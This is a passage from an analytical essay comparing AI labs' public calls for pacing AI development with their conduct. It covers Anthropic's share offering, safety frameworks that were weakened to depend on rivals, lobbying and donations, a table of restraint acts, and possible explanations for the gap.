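Nolan was struck by how much the company disclosed in its prospectus, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the company had played down the danger in the same prospectus and mentioned it only briefly. Warnings in a prospectus protect a company from lawsuits, so even an insincere company would include them. Statements about the business plan are more informative, because investors can sue over false ones.

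Investors were not put off. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Even at the offer price, the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, up from $965 billion in May.

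So investors didn't expect pacing to cost them much. They may have doubted that it would happen, thought that a shared slowdown would protect the leader, or cared more about Anthropic's revenue. A better test would be whether a lab's shares fall on the day it announces a specific limit, as they should if investors believe the limit will hurt the lab.

### How the safety frameworks changed

The labs wrote their promises to stop in 2023, when their models were far from the thresholds and the promises required them to give up almost nothing. In 2025 and 2026, as the models got closer, the labs made more of their promises depend on what their rivals did.

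When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that tight security at one developer would achieve much less if others did not match it.

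Anthropic's record in 2025 was mixed. In May it switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed them. Days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard it would have to meet, so that it no longer covered model theft by some employees. In February 2026 it dropped its promise never to train a model without adequate safety measures. Nolan reports that the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, and that the company called this a pragmatic response to a changed political and competitive landscape.

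The labs have therefore been better at keeping promises to add safeguards than promises to stop. A lab that never meant to stop would be expected to act this way, but so would a lab that had hoped its rivals would make the same promise and gave up when they didn't.

Whatever the motive, promises that depend on rivals can lower safety standards across labs. Suppose one lab's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and another's rate 4. If the more careful lab may weaken its safeguards as long as they stay above its rival's, it can drop to 5. The least careful lab then strongly influences how careful the others are.

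### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI's lobbying has often contradicted its public statements. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. The year before, OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and testing for the largest models. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws.

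Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it even though it would have covered his own lab, so he risked more by supporting it than by writing "Dario is right". Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, including reducing the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, which Newsom signed. Amodei's current proposal would let the government block risky training, the kind of power Anthropic had wanted to reduce two years earlier.

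Leading the Future, a campaign group that fights state AI rules and backs industry-friendly candidates, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of its first large donors, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The group's early targets included Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and would later ask the labs to agree on a pacing framework. But in November 2026 Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability. Either he had changed his mind or he saw no conflict between opposing state laws and wanting shared limits.

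Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation was public, irreversible and consistent with Anthropic's speeches. But it equalled only about half a day of the company's revenue at the time, and a lab that wanted rules to burden its rivals might have made the same donation.

Spending on federal lobbying is smaller still. By their own disclosures, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on it in 2025, while Meta spent more than $26 million. The amounts matter less than which bills the lobbyists support, but companies only have to disclose which bills they lobbied on, not which side they took.

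### Comparing the acts

| Act | Cost to the lab | Can the lab reverse it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones its share offering | Small, if it already preferred 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI halts some training after the break-in | Significant, by its own account | Yes, and it had begun restarting work by August | Barely |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Some sales for nine weeks | Yes | Yes |
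| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Possibly billions in revenue | Only with embarrassment | Yes |
| Anthropic admits METR | Staff time and some embarrassment | Yes, and it ended one check | In part |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Six weeks of its lead | Yes | Only through evaluators |
| Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone | Criticism | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic signs computing contracts | Hundreds of billions over many years | Mostly not | Yes, in outline |
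| Anthropic funds Public First Action | Half a day's revenue | No | Yes |

The largest commitment in the table is to growth, and it is also one of the hardest to reverse. The acts that directly slowed research were the most difficult for outsiders to check.

### Could the labs just stop?

ABC News pointed out in September that the leading labs could, in theory, slow down whenever they liked. Sacks dared them to do it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month, saying the labs were "gambling with our lives".

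Their usual answer is that rivals would carry on. Amodei's further reason for staying in the race is that a leading lab can improve the others by example, which he calls the *Race to the Top*. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes "a real tension", because leading gives a lab more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

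There is some evidence that labs copy each other's good examples. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Altman promised to admit evaluators within hours of Amodei making the same promise. But labs can also copy bad examples. OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its rivals' conduct, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its central promise and committed itself to matching its rivals.

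Anthropic could afford to stop training for six months. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion in late October, and the share sale added about $79 billion before fees. Together, these would cover nearly two years of computing bills, at an average of $108 billion a year, if it had no revenue and no other expenses. But Anthropic says it must keep its place at the frontier.

Whether that is a good reason depends on whether Anthropic's presence in the race raises or lowers the risk, which nobody knows. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Suppose it is 20% with Anthropic in the race. The company should stay if the chance would be 22% without it, and leave if it would be 18%. No one can measure a difference of two percentage points here. Anthropic's people may well be right, but they are badly placed to judge because they have hundreds of billions of dollars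 at stake in the answer.

Besides stopping or racing, a lab could sign an *assurance contract*, a promise that takes effect only once enough others have signed. For example, Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days between models, and to pay a $10 billion penalty if it didn't, starting on the day that OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI made the same promise. It would risk nothing by signing first. Antitrust law is an obstacle, but the contract could require government approval before taking effect. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to pause if others verifiably did is the closest any lab has come to such a contract, but it carried no penalty.

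### Three explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that the labs don't mean it. They gain goodwill by asking for a slowdown and lose nothing as long as it never happens. If so, we would expect them to choose acts of restraint that require little sacrifice or are easy to reverse, avoid assurance contracts, and support pacing in general while their lobbyists contest each definition. Some of the record fits this explanation, especially OpenAI's before 2026, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its search for its own incidents do not.

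Insincerity also comes in degrees. If Karpf is right that Amodei's concern is real but comes second to commerce, it matters how much revenue or lead Anthropic would give up for safety. So far it has given up perhaps billions in revenue and about six weeks of lead.

Another explanation is that the labs face a collective-action problem. Each sincerely wants a common rule but keeps racing until there is one. This fits the computing contracts, the weakened promises and the requests for a law. But a lab can also use it to excuse almost anything it does in the meantime. A lab that relies on this explanation should at least take every step that wouldn't make it fall behind. It could stop redacting findings that rivals couldn't use, let METR finish the check on computing power, and give someone outside the company the authority to halt a training run in an emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose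 a contract that would grant this authority, since evaluators today can only warn or publish.

The gap may also come from disagreement inside the labs, where the people who write essays about risk are often not the people who negotiate for data centres. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and has said that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Unlike Coxon, he has stayed. Many of their colleagues doubt that their strongest models are safe to release. At Meta, the chief scientist signed a letter whose aims the chief executive rejects.

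Internal disagreement is a weaker excuse at Anthropic than elsewhere, because the founders hold most of the votes and several of them signed the July letter. If they wanted Anthropic to slow down alone, few people could stop them. Disagreement may explain more at OpenAI, where the president was funding a campaign against state rules while safety researchers were asking for more of them. If disagreement is why a lab's conduct doesn't match its words, that conduct should change when particular people join, leave or lose an argument, even if its rivals have done nothing new.

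The labs' internal documents would help distinguish between these explanations. A company that expects a shared slowdown should have a budget that assumes slower growth and fewer chips. An insincere company would have no reason to draw one up. In a divided company, the policy staff might have such a budget that the finance staff had never seen. California's lawsuit could bring some of OpenAI's records into court, but the case is about the break-in and may not cover the company's growth plans.

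The best test would be how labs responded to a law. Suppose Congress required every American lab to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next. A lab that had raced only because its rivals did would comply promptly and ask for strict enforcement against everyone, including itself. An insincere lab would claim that most of its research didn't count as "improving capabilities" and so was exempt. A divided lab might do both, depending on which department dealt with the regulator.
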